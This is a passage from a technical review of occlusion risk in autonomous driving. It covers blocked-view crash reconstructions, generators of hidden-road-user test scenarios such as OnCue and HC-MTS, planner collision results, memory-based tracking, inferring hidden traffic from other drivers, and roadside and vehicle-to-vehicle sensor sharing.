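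The queue in the next two lanes hid the Honda until the Uber car was within 10 feet (3 m) of the stop line. Even with no delay and braking at 1 g, the car needed 49 feet (15 m) to stop. The Honda's driver could see only about 10 feet into the last lane, and the Uber car was more than 50 feet away. The simulation reproduces the vehicles' paths to show the sightlines. It supports the blocked-view explanation but doesn't test any planner.

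The same group worked out how to find such blind zones on a map before any traffic arrives. The software draws lines from the point where a driver has to decide whether to proceed to every meter of the conflicting lane. If a line crosses another lane where vehicles could queue, the software marks that meter as potentially hidden. For a car going straight, the decision point is the last place where it can begin braking and stop in time. At 20 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², that is 50 m before the conflict point.

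The group also estimated how often a layout like Tempe's would produce a dangerous encounter. Turning cars arrive at random at an average rate q, and oncoming cars use the freely flowing lane at a rate p. A turning driver takes s seconds to wait and cross, and two cars are in danger if they reach the same spot within b seconds of each other. If the turning driver can't see the oncoming car and goes anyway, the chance of danger is

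P = q/(p + q) × (e^(−p(s − b)) − e^(−p(s + b)))

With a turning car every 30 s, an oncoming car every 20 s, s = 6 s and b = 1 s, the chance is about 3 percent. A city could measure these inputs at each junction, but the formula assumes nobody brakes.

### Adding vehicles to recorded traffic

A reconstruction covers only one crash. To find others, Kahn and colleagues inserted extra vehicles into their recordings of a busy Canadian intersection. They spaced the vehicles at regular distances along the lanes, gave them speeds typical of the real traffic, and kept each one that hid one road user from another.

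To decide which of these blocked views mattered, they used hypergames, a kind of game theory for players who don't all know who else is playing. Each simulated driver chooses a maneuver that trades safety against progress, allowing for what the other drivers will do. The software works out the scene once as if every vehicle were transparent, and once with each driver ignoring whoever is hidden. The dynamic occlusion risk is the difference:

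risk = closest gap if everyone can see everyone − closest gap if drivers ignore hidden vehicles

In the left turn past the delivery truck, suppose the car would wait if it could see the motorcycle, and the two would never come closer than 6 m. If the truck hides the motorcycle and they collide, the closest gap falls from 6 m to zero, so the risk is 6 m. If the motorcycle turns off before the junction and the closest gap is the same whether or not the car can see it, the risk is zero even though the view is blocked.

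The inserted vehicles raised the number of blocked views from 1,534 to 105,914 and the number of collisions from 2 to 80, which Kahn and colleagues present as a 4,000 percent gain. But the share of blocked views that ended in a collision was 0.08 percent, compared with 0.13 percent in the original recordings, though that difference means little because the original recordings had only two collisions. The method finds more collisions by generating many more arrangements, without targeting the dangerous ones.

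Of the 80 collisions, 78 involved a left turn across oncoming traffic, and 53 were front to front. The two vehicles came into view of each other 0.5 to 3 s before impact, 1.65 s on average. An average driver, who takes 1.3 to 1.5 s to react, would have had 0.15 to 0.35 s left to act.

By the formula used earlier for the pedestrian and the van, a driver with a 1.65 s window who brakes at 6.9 m/s² after 1.3 s can stop short of the contact point only from about 11 mph or less. With the same window, an automated car that brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.2 s can stop from about 52 mph, unless it is already across the other vehicle's path. At the shortest window, 0.5 s, the automated car's limit also drops to about 11 mph. Many of these 80 scenes would therefore be hard for a person but fairly easy for an automated car.

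If a generator inserts only the occluder, there may be no one behind it on a collision course. The University of Waterloo group's later generator therefore inserts the conflicting vehicle too. It uses nuPlan, a simulator with 1,500 hours of recorded driving from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. PDM-Closed, a planner that scores candidate paths and picks the best, drives the simulated vehicles, so they can respond to one another.

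The generator runs each scene twice, once with the occluder blocking the view and once with the vehicles able to see through it. It keeps the scene only if the vehicles collide in the first run but not in the second. This is good evidence that the blocked view helped cause that collision with that planner, though a planner that brakes sooner might have avoided it. Dykhne's thesis, *Automated Generation of Dynamic Occlusion-Caused Collisions*, partly addresses this by also evaluating scenes on whether the collision still happens with faster reactions.

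### Choosing the moment of exposure

Ma and colleagues' system, OnCue, makes a hidden road user appear earlier or later in recordings from Waymo's cars while keeping the rest of the encounter the same.

OnCue times the hidden road user against a reference car, because planners drive differently and the timing can't depend on the one under test. The reference car follows the recorded route under simple rules for speed and following distance. It responds to the recorded traffic but not to the inserted road user. If it reaches the chosen contact point after 5 s and the researchers want a reaction window of 1.5 s, the hidden road user must come into view at 3.5 s and reach the contact point at 5 s.

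OnCue works backward from these times. It finds the first place on the road user's route that the reference car could see at 3.5 s, then a hidden starting position from which a person, cyclist or vehicle could reach that place at a realistic speed. A neural network trained on recorded traffic proposes 64 paths through the two points. Software then checks whether each path has a hidden approach, results in contact and gives a window within 0.2 s of the one requested.

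A hidden road user has to appear and arrive at the requested times, not just with the right window between them. If a cyclist appears and arrives half a second late, the window is still 1.5 s, but the recorded cars have moved and may be blocking the cyclist's way. Among paths that passed the checks, the share that met both requested times to within 0.2 s ranged from 90.1 percent for vehicles to 96.6 percent for pedestrians. In a smaller comparison, removing the two timed points cut the share for pedestrians from 96.8 to 66.3 percent.

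Most requests fail before this stage because the scene has nowhere suitable to hide a road user. For vehicles, only 5.2 percent of requests produced a test with both times right, but that still gave 13,572 valid tests from 33,648 recordings. The researchers found three qualifying conflicts among the road users already in those recordings.

Ma and colleagues also ran five existing generators, which search for movements that make a car crash. OnCue matched the requested window in 92.8 percent of cases, and the best of the others did so in 42.1 percent. This comparison favors OnCue because it included only requests that OnCue had already fulfilled, and the other generators have no setting for the window. Across all vehicle requests with a hidden starting position, OnCue matched the window in 40.2 percent of cases and the best of the others in 27.3 percent.

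### Could anyone have avoided it?

OnCue then checks whether a collision was avoidable. It tests up to 1,316 maneuvers by the reference car, including braking, accelerating, swerving and changing lanes, to find one that the car can perform without hitting anyone. The maneuvers start at exposure. If none works, the software repeats the search from the earlier moment when the car would have seen the road user if the occluder had been transparent.

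A test is "Reactive" if some maneuver avoids the collision after the hidden road user comes into view, and "Anticipatory" if one does so only with the earlier view. If neither search finds such a maneuver, the test is "Unresolved". The delivery truck example with the motorcycle 50 m away would probably be Anticipatory, because the car had already entered the rider's lane by the time it could stop.

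The researchers gave planners 644 tests, including 484 Reactive and 145 Anticipatory ones. They chose this mix deliberately, although Anticipatory tests were rare in the much larger pool of generated encounters. In one comparison, Anticipatory tests made up 162 of 23,312 tests with pedestrians and 313 of 9,608 with vehicles.

Running each scene with and without the occluder identifies crashes that a clear view would have prevented, but a better response could also have prevented some of them. Ma and colleagues ran this comparison on 515 of their own tests and found 56 in which PDM-Closed crashed only when its view was blocked. According to the labels, the reference car could still have avoided the road user in 35 of those 56 after the road user came into view.

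The labels also depend on how the maneuver search is set up. The search is given everyone's future movements and starts at the instant of exposure. With a delay of 0.3 s, 85 percent of the Reactive tests still had a safe maneuver, and with 0.5 s, 78 percent did. Expanding the library from 288 maneuvers to the full 1,316 turned 18 percent of the Anticipatory cyclist tests into Reactive ones, and a still larger library might convert more.

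The car's speed matters most. When the researchers lowered the reference car's target speed by 20 percent, only 47 percent of the Anticipatory cyclist tests and 54 percent of the Anticipatory pedestrian tests kept that label, and nearly all the others became Reactive. A collision that no reflexes could prevent at one speed may be easy to avoid at a slightly lower one, as in the Santa Monica crash, where driving about 1 mph slower would have made the difference.

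### More time helps one planner and not the other

The researchers then set the reaction window to 1, 2 and 3 s in each of 291 situations, keeping the scene, the hidden road user's route and the contact point the same. They tested PDM-Closed, the planner from the Waterloo work; LatentDriver, a planner that learned to drive from recordings; and a simple rule-based driver that responds only to what it can see.

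| Hidden road user | Window | Simple driver | PDM-Closed | LatentDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 s | 42.2% | 66.7% | 88.6% |
| Pedestrian | 3 s | 0% | 18.2% | 95.4% |
| Cyclist | 1 s | 51.5% | 59.1% | 66.0% |
| Cyclist | 3 s | 8.6% | 5.5% | 82.0% |
| Vehicle | 1 s | 92.5% | 92.1% | 76.2% |
| Vehicle | 3 s | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |

The percentages are collision rates. Each planner's column includes only the situations in which its runs were usable at every window, so comparisons down a column are more reliable than comparisons across a row.

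PDM-Closed uses the extra time when it has longer to react, but LatentDriver crashes more often. In 29 cyclist situations, LatentDriver avoided a collision at 1 s but not at 3 s. It was running about a second ahead of the reference car in those situations, so at 1 s it had probably passed the contact point before the cyclist arrived. It didn't brake to avoid the cyclist at 3 s either, and its median peak braking was zero.

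That only partly explains why a longer window would be worse. The likely reason is that a road user with a short window has to cross the visible stretch faster. One second before the planned contact, a cyclist doing 5 m/s is still 5 m away, so a car that arrives a second early gets past. A cyclist doing 1.5 m/s is only 1.5 m away, so the car may clip them. Because the test changes the road user's speed along with the warning time, the two effects are hard to separate.

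LatentDriver's input is also limited to road users in an area 80 m long and 20 m wide around the car, so it can miss someone in plain view more than 10 m to the side. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s would enter that area about 2 s before reaching the middle of the car's path. Making the occluders transparent left its collision rates almost unchanged, so its failures in these tests provide little evidence about the effects of blocked views.

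### Slowing for hidden places or slowing everywhere

Comparing two cautious versions of the simple driver shows how much anticipation helps. The occlusion-aware version brakes for road users that might be hidden near parked vehicles and in crossing lanes. The other ignores hidden areas and aims for 30 percent of normal speed everywhere, or 9 mph on a 30 mph street. Ma and colleagues chose 30 percent because the two versions then covered about the same distance in a set of development scenes.

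The table gives results on the 145 Anticipatory tests. Each cell has the collision rate, then the median distance the car covers in 4 s when nobody is hidden.

| Planner | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple driver | 100%, 41 m | 100%, 43 m | 100%, 63 m |
| Slow everywhere | 12%, 24 m | 21%, 24 m | 11%, 37 m |
| Occlusion-aware | 24%, 17 m | 33%, 21 m | 16%, 49 m |
| PDM-Closed | 84%, 41 m | 88%, 43 m | 69%, 61 m |
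| LatentDriver | 74%, 46 m | 79%, 46 m | 90%, 64 m |

The simple driver's 100 percent follows almost by definition, because it drives much like the reference car, and an Anticipatory test is one in which the reference car can't avoid a collision once the hidden road user is exposed.

The occlusion-aware driver, which imagines hidden road users, avoided most of these collisions. But with hidden pedestrians and cyclists, the driver that was slow everywhere had fewer collisions and also got farther than the occlusion-aware driver. The occlusion-aware driver had an advantage only with hidden vehicles, where it covered 12 m more in 4 s but had a few more collisions.

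These results are a fair criticism of that particular rule, which seems to brake too hard in some places and too little in others, but they give little support for driving slowly everywhere. Every scene in the test set has somewhere to hide a road user, so the tests leave out the long stretches of open road where the occlusion-aware driver would go at normal speed and the always-slow driver would still be driving slowly.

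In some tests, the occlusion-aware driver collided more often when it could see everything. In the Reactive cyclist tests, it collided in 10 percent of cases with its view blocked and in 22 percent with transparent occluders, the same as the simple driver. With a clear view, it no longer accounted for hidden road users, so it did not slow down for them. Some of the benefit of caution about hidden places comes from already driving more slowly when a visible cyclist does something unexpected.

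Ma and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of runs with a safe response, on which the cautious drivers score much lower. The occlusion-aware driver avoided the pedestrian in 76 percent of Anticipatory pedestrian tests but scored 10 percent on this measure. A run fails if the car falls too far behind the reference car or never gets close enough for a waiting pedestrian to step out. These rules stop a planner from passing the test by hardly moving, but they also give no credit to a driver who sensibly slowed down early.

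### Training on the tests

Each Reactive or Anticipatory test comes with a maneuver that avoids the collision, so the researchers could use these maneuvers as training data. They retrained one copy of LatentDriver on an equal mix of recorded driving and OnCue's safe maneuvers and, for comparison, another copy on recorded driving alone for the same number of steps.

| LatentDriver version | Collisions with hidden road user | Safe responses | Contact with others | Distance in 8 s |
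|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 73.3% | 8.1% | 17.5% | 103.1 m |
| Retrained on recordings | 78.4% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 71.1 m |
| Retrained on recordings and OnCue | 23.7% | 37.8% | 4.6% | 58.4 m |

The first two columns cover the 484 Reactive tests, which came from different drives than the training material, and the others cover all 644. Between the two retrained versions, the lessons cut collisions by 54.8 percentage points and shortened the distance by 12.7 m, or 18 percent. Compared with the released model, collisions fell by 49.6 points and distance fell by 44.7 m. Most of that lost distance came from retraining on recordings with different route information.

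A planner that just drives more slowly would also have fewer collisions. To measure this effect, the researchers slowed the version trained only on recordings until it covered the same distance as the OnCue version. Slowing alone produced 57 percent of the improvement. The other 43 percent, about 23 points, came from responding better. The slowed car rarely made a safe response.

The improvement also carried over to hidden vehicles whose movements came from other generators, where collisions fell by 46 points. A second learned planner, PlanT, improved by 23 points on the same tests. These tests kept OnCue's starting positions and occluders, so they are better evidence about unfamiliar movements than about unfamiliar places.

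The drawbacks of the retraining were clearest in ordinary traffic. The researchers found 148 recorded encounters with another road user who could reach the car's path and let the retrained planners drive through them without adding any road users. Contact with that road user rose from 3.4 percent to 23.4 percent after the OnCue training, mostly because cars behind ran into the planner's car after it slowed or stopped. Those cars were replaying their recorded movements and couldn't brake. When the researchers let them brake, the rate fell to between 4 and 6 percent, depending on how late they reacted.

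PlanT's contact rate was 2.5 percent if the followers noticed it slowing after a tenth of a second and 11.3 percent if they took a full second. Real followers do brake, but not always in time. More than half the crashes in the California reports that Li and colleagues analyzed were rear-end collisions. A planner that slows at every blocked view could avoid some collisions with hidden road users but be hit from behind more often.

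The researchers made the planner less hesitant by training LatentDriver only on maneuvers that began after exposure, in situations where a quick response was enough. It drove 65.1 m in 8 s instead of 58.4 m, and its collision rate was still 51.6 points lower than that of the version without OnCue.

### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

In OnCue, researchers choose when the hidden road user arrives. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* describes HC-MTS, a method that searches for the hidden vehicle that would cause the car the most trouble.

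The software first places thousands of possible vehicles and pedestrians, with various speeds, throughout the hidden areas of a recorded Waymo scene. It then traces each one backward in time and discards it if every possible past path would have crossed ground that the car had already seen to be empty. The worst-case planners use the same memory method, but they apply it to a whole area instead of to individual guesses.

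In eight scenes, extending the memory from one earlier frame to 20 (about 2 s) cut the average number of possible hidden road users from 3,735 to 3,046, or 18 percent. The reduction ranged from 5 to 35 percent across scenes. The longer memory ruled out pedestrians slightly more often than vehicles, because a vehicle could have come from farther back along a hidden lane.

The second stage is a contest. The software looks for paths from the remaining vehicle positions that would hit the car on its current plan and obey the traffic rules. For each path, it finds the car's best escape, scored on progress and comfort, and keeps the path that leaves the car with the lowest score:

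worst case = min over hidden paths of (max over the car's responses of the car's score)

The escape becomes the car's new plan, and the search repeats until it can't lower the score any further. Undisturbed driving scores 100. In six of the eight scenes, the software found a vehicle that would have hit the car on its original plan. The car could avoid the vehicle in all six, with final scores between 85 and 96. In the other two scenes, the software found no such vehicle.

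Finding no dangerous vehicle in a limited search doesn't show that none exists. "Avoidable" is also generous, because the method uses the hidden vehicle's path to work out the car's response, without making the car wait until the vehicle comes into view. Some of the six could therefore be what OnCue calls Anticipatory, where a real planner that waited to see the vehicle would crash. The search also takes the place of a planner, so the eight scenes test the method without measuring how well any planner drives.

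HC-MTS starts with everyone who could be hidden at a given moment and identifies which of them matter. OnCue lacks this search and instead checks that a road user stays out of the reference car's view during the approach. Combining HC-MTS's search with OnCue's rule that the car can act only after the road user comes into view would give a much harder test.

### What the recordings and scripts leave out

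A recording contains only the road users that the recording car detected at some point. Someone who stayed hidden behind a van the whole time isn't in the data, so researchers can't tell from recordings how often hidden places are occupied. Risk-based planners need that frequency for their starting estimates. Researchers fill the gap by inserting road users of their own choosing, and the resulting collision rates apply only to these staged encounters.

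Recordings also lack detail about what blocks the view. OnCue has the positions of other vehicles but no detailed model of buildings and hedges. It treats almost everything more than 4 m outside the roads, crosswalks and recorded paths as blocking the view. As a result, it counts open lawns as obstructions and misses hedges close to the curb.

Perception in these simulators is close to perfect. Once enough rays reach a road user, the planner receives their position without error or delay. OnCue's tests with delays of 0.3 and 0.5 s roughly show the effect of slower software, but they don't cover cases where the sensors miss someone entirely or the software briefly mistakes a half-visible cyclist for part of a parked car.

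The inserted road users follow a fixed path and don't look, brake or swerve. The National Academies found that in many real left turns the approaching driver slows down. Scripted traffic should therefore make tests harsher than real driving. OnCue's recorded traffic doesn't react to the inserted road user either. In 46 percent of OnCue's vehicle tests in the comparison of generators, the inserted vehicle touched another recorded road user.

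When Ma and colleagues removed every test with this fault from the 644, the trends for pedestrians and cyclists held. For vehicles, only 6 of the 31 Anticipatory tests remained, too few to confirm a trend. PDM-Closed's vehicles in the Waterloo simulations do respond to one another, but they all drive in the same style.

Moving a planner into a new simulator can also change its results. Ma and colleagues made three changes to PDM-Closed, including making its emergency brake stronger and letting it work at any speed. Without these changes, its collision rate on Reactive tests would have been 49.8 percent instead of 29.8 percent. Another team testing the published version could reasonably report much worse results.

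It is hardest to check whether the generated encounters look like real ones. The researchers found that their generated pedestrians' speeds were closer to recorded speeds than those from a simple preset plan. But the 33,648 recordings contained only three natural conflicts, all with reaction windows of 4 s or more and all avoidable after the hidden road user came into view. They therefore include no natural example of the short-notice encounters that cause planners the most trouble.

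## Can memory, other drivers' behaviour or shared sensors reveal what is hidden?

An autonomous vehicle sometimes has information about a stretch of road it can't see. It may have seen a motorcycle before a truck blocked its view, a driver with a better view may be braking for someone, or a sensor on a pole may cover the lane. All of this evidence works better as a reason to wait than as a reason to go. A remembered motorcycle or a braking driver suggests that someone is there, but the lane may be occupied even when the vehicle has neither clue.

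### Remembering a road user who has disappeared

Worst-case planners keep a record of which ground was empty. A car can also keep track of a particular person or vehicle after losing sight of them. Many learned driving systems do this badly, partly because of how researchers train and score them. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *BeyondSight* that about 30 percent of the road users in nuScenes, a widely used set of 1,000 recorded drives, are completely out of view at any moment. Researchers usually delete the label of any road user that no lidar or radar pulse reaches. A model trained on those labels learns to stop tracking a pedestrian who walks behind a van, and the standard scoring penalizes a model that continues.

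Papais and colleagues restored the missing labels by filling in each road user's path between sightings, or by extending it for a short time after the last one. This raised the number of labels from 932,000 to 1.33 million. They then built BeyondSight by modifying SparseDrive, a planner that turns camera images into a planned path and keeps a running list of road users. BeyondSight first estimates where each remembered road user is now from its earlier motion, without using the new images. It then detects road users in those images and merges the two lists, keeping the more confident estimate of each one.

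On a detection score from 0 to 1, SparseDrive scored 0 for hidden road users and 0.021 after retraining on the new labels. BeyondSight scored 0.249. It ran at almost the same speed as SparseDrive and did no worse at detecting visible road users.

The effect on planning was smaller. The average distance between the planned path and the path the recorded car took fell from 61 to 54 cm, and the collision rate fell from 0.08 to 0.07 percent. In 600 samples selected because a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 m of the planned path in the next 4 s, the distance fell from 64 to 56 cm and the collision rate from 0.163 to 0.08. If those rates are percentages, like the others in the paper, the difference is half a sample in 600, so the halving probably reflects very few plans. The test also replays recordings, so neither planner ever drove the path it chose.

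Memory helps most when the object blocking the view moves, as when a bus pulls alongside and hides a cyclist the car has already detected. It would help in the delivery truck example if the car had seen the motorcycle from farther back. It can't help with someone who was never in view, such as a driver behind a corner building. The girl in Santa Monica got out of a queuing vehicle on the side away from the Waymo car, so memory probably wouldn't have helped there either.

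A memory also goes out of date quickly. With the acceleration and braking limits used earlier for a visible vehicle, a motorcycle that disappears at 15 m/s could be anywhere in a 22 m stretch of lane after 2 s. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of remembered road users can become less accurate during long occlusions. Their restored labels also assume smooth motion, so they leave out sudden turns made while hidden, like the one Waymo described in its San Francisco cyclist crash.

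### Reading the drivers who can see

A car in the next lane may block the view of a crosswalk that its own driver can see clearly. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, proposed treating that driver's behavior as a sensor reading and combining it with the map using Bayes' rule:

P(person there | driver's action) = P(action | person there) × P(person there) / P(action)

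Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone is crossing, that 90 percent of drivers stop when someone is, and that 10 percent stop for some other reason when no one is. Seeing a driver stop raises the chance that someone is crossing to 32 percent, while seeing the driver carry on lowers it to 0.6 percent, but only if the driver was looking.

In a driving simulator, five people made 1,440 approaches to a crosswalk where a pedestrian sometimes stepped out from behind a bus stop. Maps that used the drivers' behavior had an average error score of 0.169, compared with 1.085 for maps that ignored it. Afolabi and colleagues then used 346 video clips of real crossings to measure the probability their method gave to the pedestrian's true position. A method with no information about the driver would have given it a probability of 0.064.

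| What the driver was doing | Probability given to the true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing | 0.080 |
| Accelerating | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

Observing a stopped driver made the estimate of the hidden area four times better, but observing a fast one made it 32 times worse. Afolabi and colleagues note that steady speed carries little information without context and that their data had few such cases. Still, a planner that treated a fast-moving car nearby as a sign of an empty crosswalk would be most wrong when that car's driver hadn't noticed the pedestrian either.

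In *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) combined evidence from several drivers, using recordings of a busy junction without traffic lights. Their neural network uses one second of a driver's movement to propose several possible maps of the 20 by 30 m area ahead of that driver, because someone moving steadily could be in traffic or on an open road. The software then merges the maps from all visible drivers. The table shows how often each method was right about the square meters of road hidden from the ego vehicle.

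| Method | Occupied squares | Empty squares | All squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues' method, extended to several drivers | 83.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| Itkina and colleagues' method | 66.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

Nearly all the squares were empty, so the overall figure mostly reflects performance on empty squares. The newer method scores better on it but misses twice as many occupied squares, which is the more dangerous mistake. The older method would more often make a car wait unnecessarily.

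In one of Itkina and colleagues' examples, the ego vehicle waits to turn left behind another left-turning car that blocks its view of oncoming traffic. When four visible drivers had stopped for a hidden car, the software correctly marked the hidden space as occupied. When the car in front began to turn, the software marked the space as free, and they suggest that the ego vehicle might then go too. This is "tagging on", the behaviour behind most of the collisions in Kahn and colleagues' simulations, and the gap may be too short for a second car. Each driver's map also reaches 30 m at most, while the left turn calculated earlier needs 58 m of clear lane.

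More recent models use the movements of all visible road users at once. *Scene Informer* (2023) estimates whether there is a road user at each of a set of points scattered through a hidden area, and where it would go next. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues found in *Don't double it* (2026) that, at the settings behind Scene Informer's high published scores, fewer than 2 in 100 of the points it flagged as occupied were correct. Some of the incorrect points were close to a real vehicle, because the model tends to flag a whole cluster of points around one vehicle.

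Rothenhäusler and colleagues' model, MatchInformer, learns to make one prediction per road user. With predictions within 2 m counted as correct, it scored 0.28 to 0.40 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Scene Informer scored 0.18 to 0.27. Both models see the previous second of traffic, so part of each score comes from memory of vehicles that had just disappeared. In one of the paper's two illustrated scenes, both models missed a hidden car that had never been in view.

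A planner can use such estimates directly. *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (2022) describes a system, believed to be the first, that connects a learned model of hidden traffic to a planner.

Other drivers' behaviour can reveal a hidden hazard where someone with a better view has a reason to react to it, as at a crosswalk with a stopped car or beside a queue. On a quiet street lined with parked vans, there may be no other driver to observe. The delivery truck in the opposing turn lane doesn't help either, because its driver is waiting for traffic from the ego vehicle's side to pass and would wait whether or not a motorcycle was coming up from behind.

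### Sharing what other sensors detect

If the truck had sensors, it could detect the motorcycle and alert the car. The simplest message gives only the sender's position and speed. A more detailed one lists the road users the sender has detected. A sender can also transmit its raw lidar points, or the intermediate features its neural network has computed from them.

In *TruckV2X*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated 64 scenes in CARLA with a tractor-trailer, a connected car and a roadside unit, a set of sensors usually mounted on a traffic-light pole. Less than 30 percent of the ground within 30 m of a passenger car is hidden, compared with more than 70 percent around a tractor-trailer with its trailer at a right angle. The trailer typically hides up to 10 road users from its own tractor on a straight road and 20 to 30 in a turn.

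Xie and colleagues then measured how many of one vehicle's hidden road users a second viewpoint could detect.

| Who needs help | Who helps | Share of hidden road users recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Truck | Over 80% in more than 60% of cases |
| Car | Roadside unit | Mostly 40–60% |
| Truck | Roadside unit | Mostly 40–60% |
| Truck | Car | Mostly 20–40% |

The truck blocking the view is often also the best source of shared sensor data, because its sensors are on the far side of the obstruction. Its usefulness falls quickly beyond about 50 m. The roadside lidar is mounted 4 m up and can't see over the 4.4 m trailer, which may partly explain the lower figures. All of these figures are upper limits that assume perfect communication.

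Actual detection was weaker. The next table shows the connected car's detection scores out of 100, which count a detection only if its outline overlaps the true one by at least half.

| What the others send | All road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 | 3.4 |
| Lists of detections | 43.7 | 7.9 |
| Network features (best of five methods) | 51.7 | 9.0 |
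| Raw lidar points | 53.2 | 11.7 |

Sharing nearly doubled the overall score but left the smallest road users poorly detected. Sending raw points also takes far more data than sending detections. A lidar in this simulation produces about 1.5 million points a second, or roughly 200 megabits per second at 16 bytes per point. A list of 50 detections sent ten times a second needs perhaps 0.2 megabits per second.

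Shared sensor data can arrive late, and a motorcycle at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in a tenth of a second. The receiver can correct for this if the message includes a time and a speed, but the correction fails if the rider brakes or turns. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) presents a way to handle late roadside data. It simulates a crash in which, according to the paper, a vehicle in the next lane hid a red-light runner from a Waymo car. The simulated car stays at the stop line throughout, so the test shows that roadside data widens the car's view, but not whether the car would have avoided the crash.

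**Alignment.** The receiver has to place the sender's detections on its own map. If the sender misjudges its heading by 2 degrees, a motorcycle 50 m away appears 1.7 m to one side, about half a lane. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) linked a real car on a test track to a simulated copy of the scene. Sharing data widened the car's view considerably, but position errors beyond a moderate level degraded perception more than rain or darkness did. Misalignment may also explain why, in the TruckV2X tests, sharing raw points worked less well than sharing features when the truck had to locate cars precisely.

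A car can't check a report about the space behind a truck until the truck moves. A false report of a motorcycle only makes the car wait, but a false all-clear could cause a crash. *ITS Fairy* (2026) describes a cautious system in which cars report to a roadside system, which uses each car's reports to work out what that car can't see and sends it only that information. The cars ignore messages sent directly by other cars and keep their usual collision avoidance running, so a lost message should leave a car no worse off than it would be without the system. The simulated tests place a building between vehicles at a merge and at a four-way junction, and deliberately drop some messages.

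*An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored occlusion risk in recorded traffic by how close two road users were, how fast they were moving relative to each other and how long one stayed hidden. The score fell substantially only when 75 to 90 percent of vehicles were connected to share sensor data, partly because both the sender and the receiver need the equipment. If half of all vehicles have it, only a quarter of pairs can share.

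The same paper also models connected cars that send warnings to unconnected ones. With 25 percent of vehicles connected, this approach did better on a risk score than the usual arrangement did with 75 percent connected, and the benefit leveled off at 50 percent. The paper did not measure crashes, and an "unconnected" car would still need some way to receive the warning.

A roadside unit avoids much of this problem, because one unit can serve every connected car that passes. It suits places where something blocks the view every day, such as a corner building or trucks waiting in a turn lane. It doesn't help when a parked van blocks the view on a street without a unit.

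### Trials and commercial use

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested a roadside lidar unit on the campus of the Institute of Science Tokyo. The unit takes control of automated cars near the junction, rather than only warning them, and hands control back afterwards. Its decisions took about 42 ms, in which a car at 25 mph covers about half a meter, and the cars kept a stopping distance of 8.5 m from pedestrians. They stopped for less time and got through the junction sooner than cars using a conventional system. If the unit fails, though, a car that has given up control needs a safe way to take it back.

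The review *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) finds that pilot projects consistently report better awareness of the surroundings when vehicles share sensor data. Showing a reduction in crashes would be harder because it would take far more driving.

In October 2026, Nissan, Subaru and Toyota demonstrated systems that link cars with road infrastructure (Chiang, 2026, *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving*). China has drafted a standard for grading roadside equipment across 20 pilot cities, and Internet Info Agency (2026) lists cooperative emergency collision avoidance among the uses considered ready.

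Sony showed a roadside system in November 2026 that detects hidden pedestrians and cyclists and displays them on a screen in the car, according to *车能"透视"盲区，路侧设备值得建吗*, an article in the self-published Chinese motoring column 凯德印象 (2026). The article describes the system as still at the demonstration stage and warns that equipment in different cities may not work together.

Baidu has taken roadside sensing furthest in principle. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that its Apollo Air system, tested at intersections in Beijing, Guangzhou and Cangzhou, is meant to let a car without sensors drive on roadside data alone. But Baidu's commercial robotaxis have their own sensors, and ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* reports that the sixth-generation car carries 40. There is little public evidence that any commercial robotaxi depends on roadside sensing to detect road users hidden from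 its own sensors. An operator that did could run a full service only where a city had installed and maintained the equipment.
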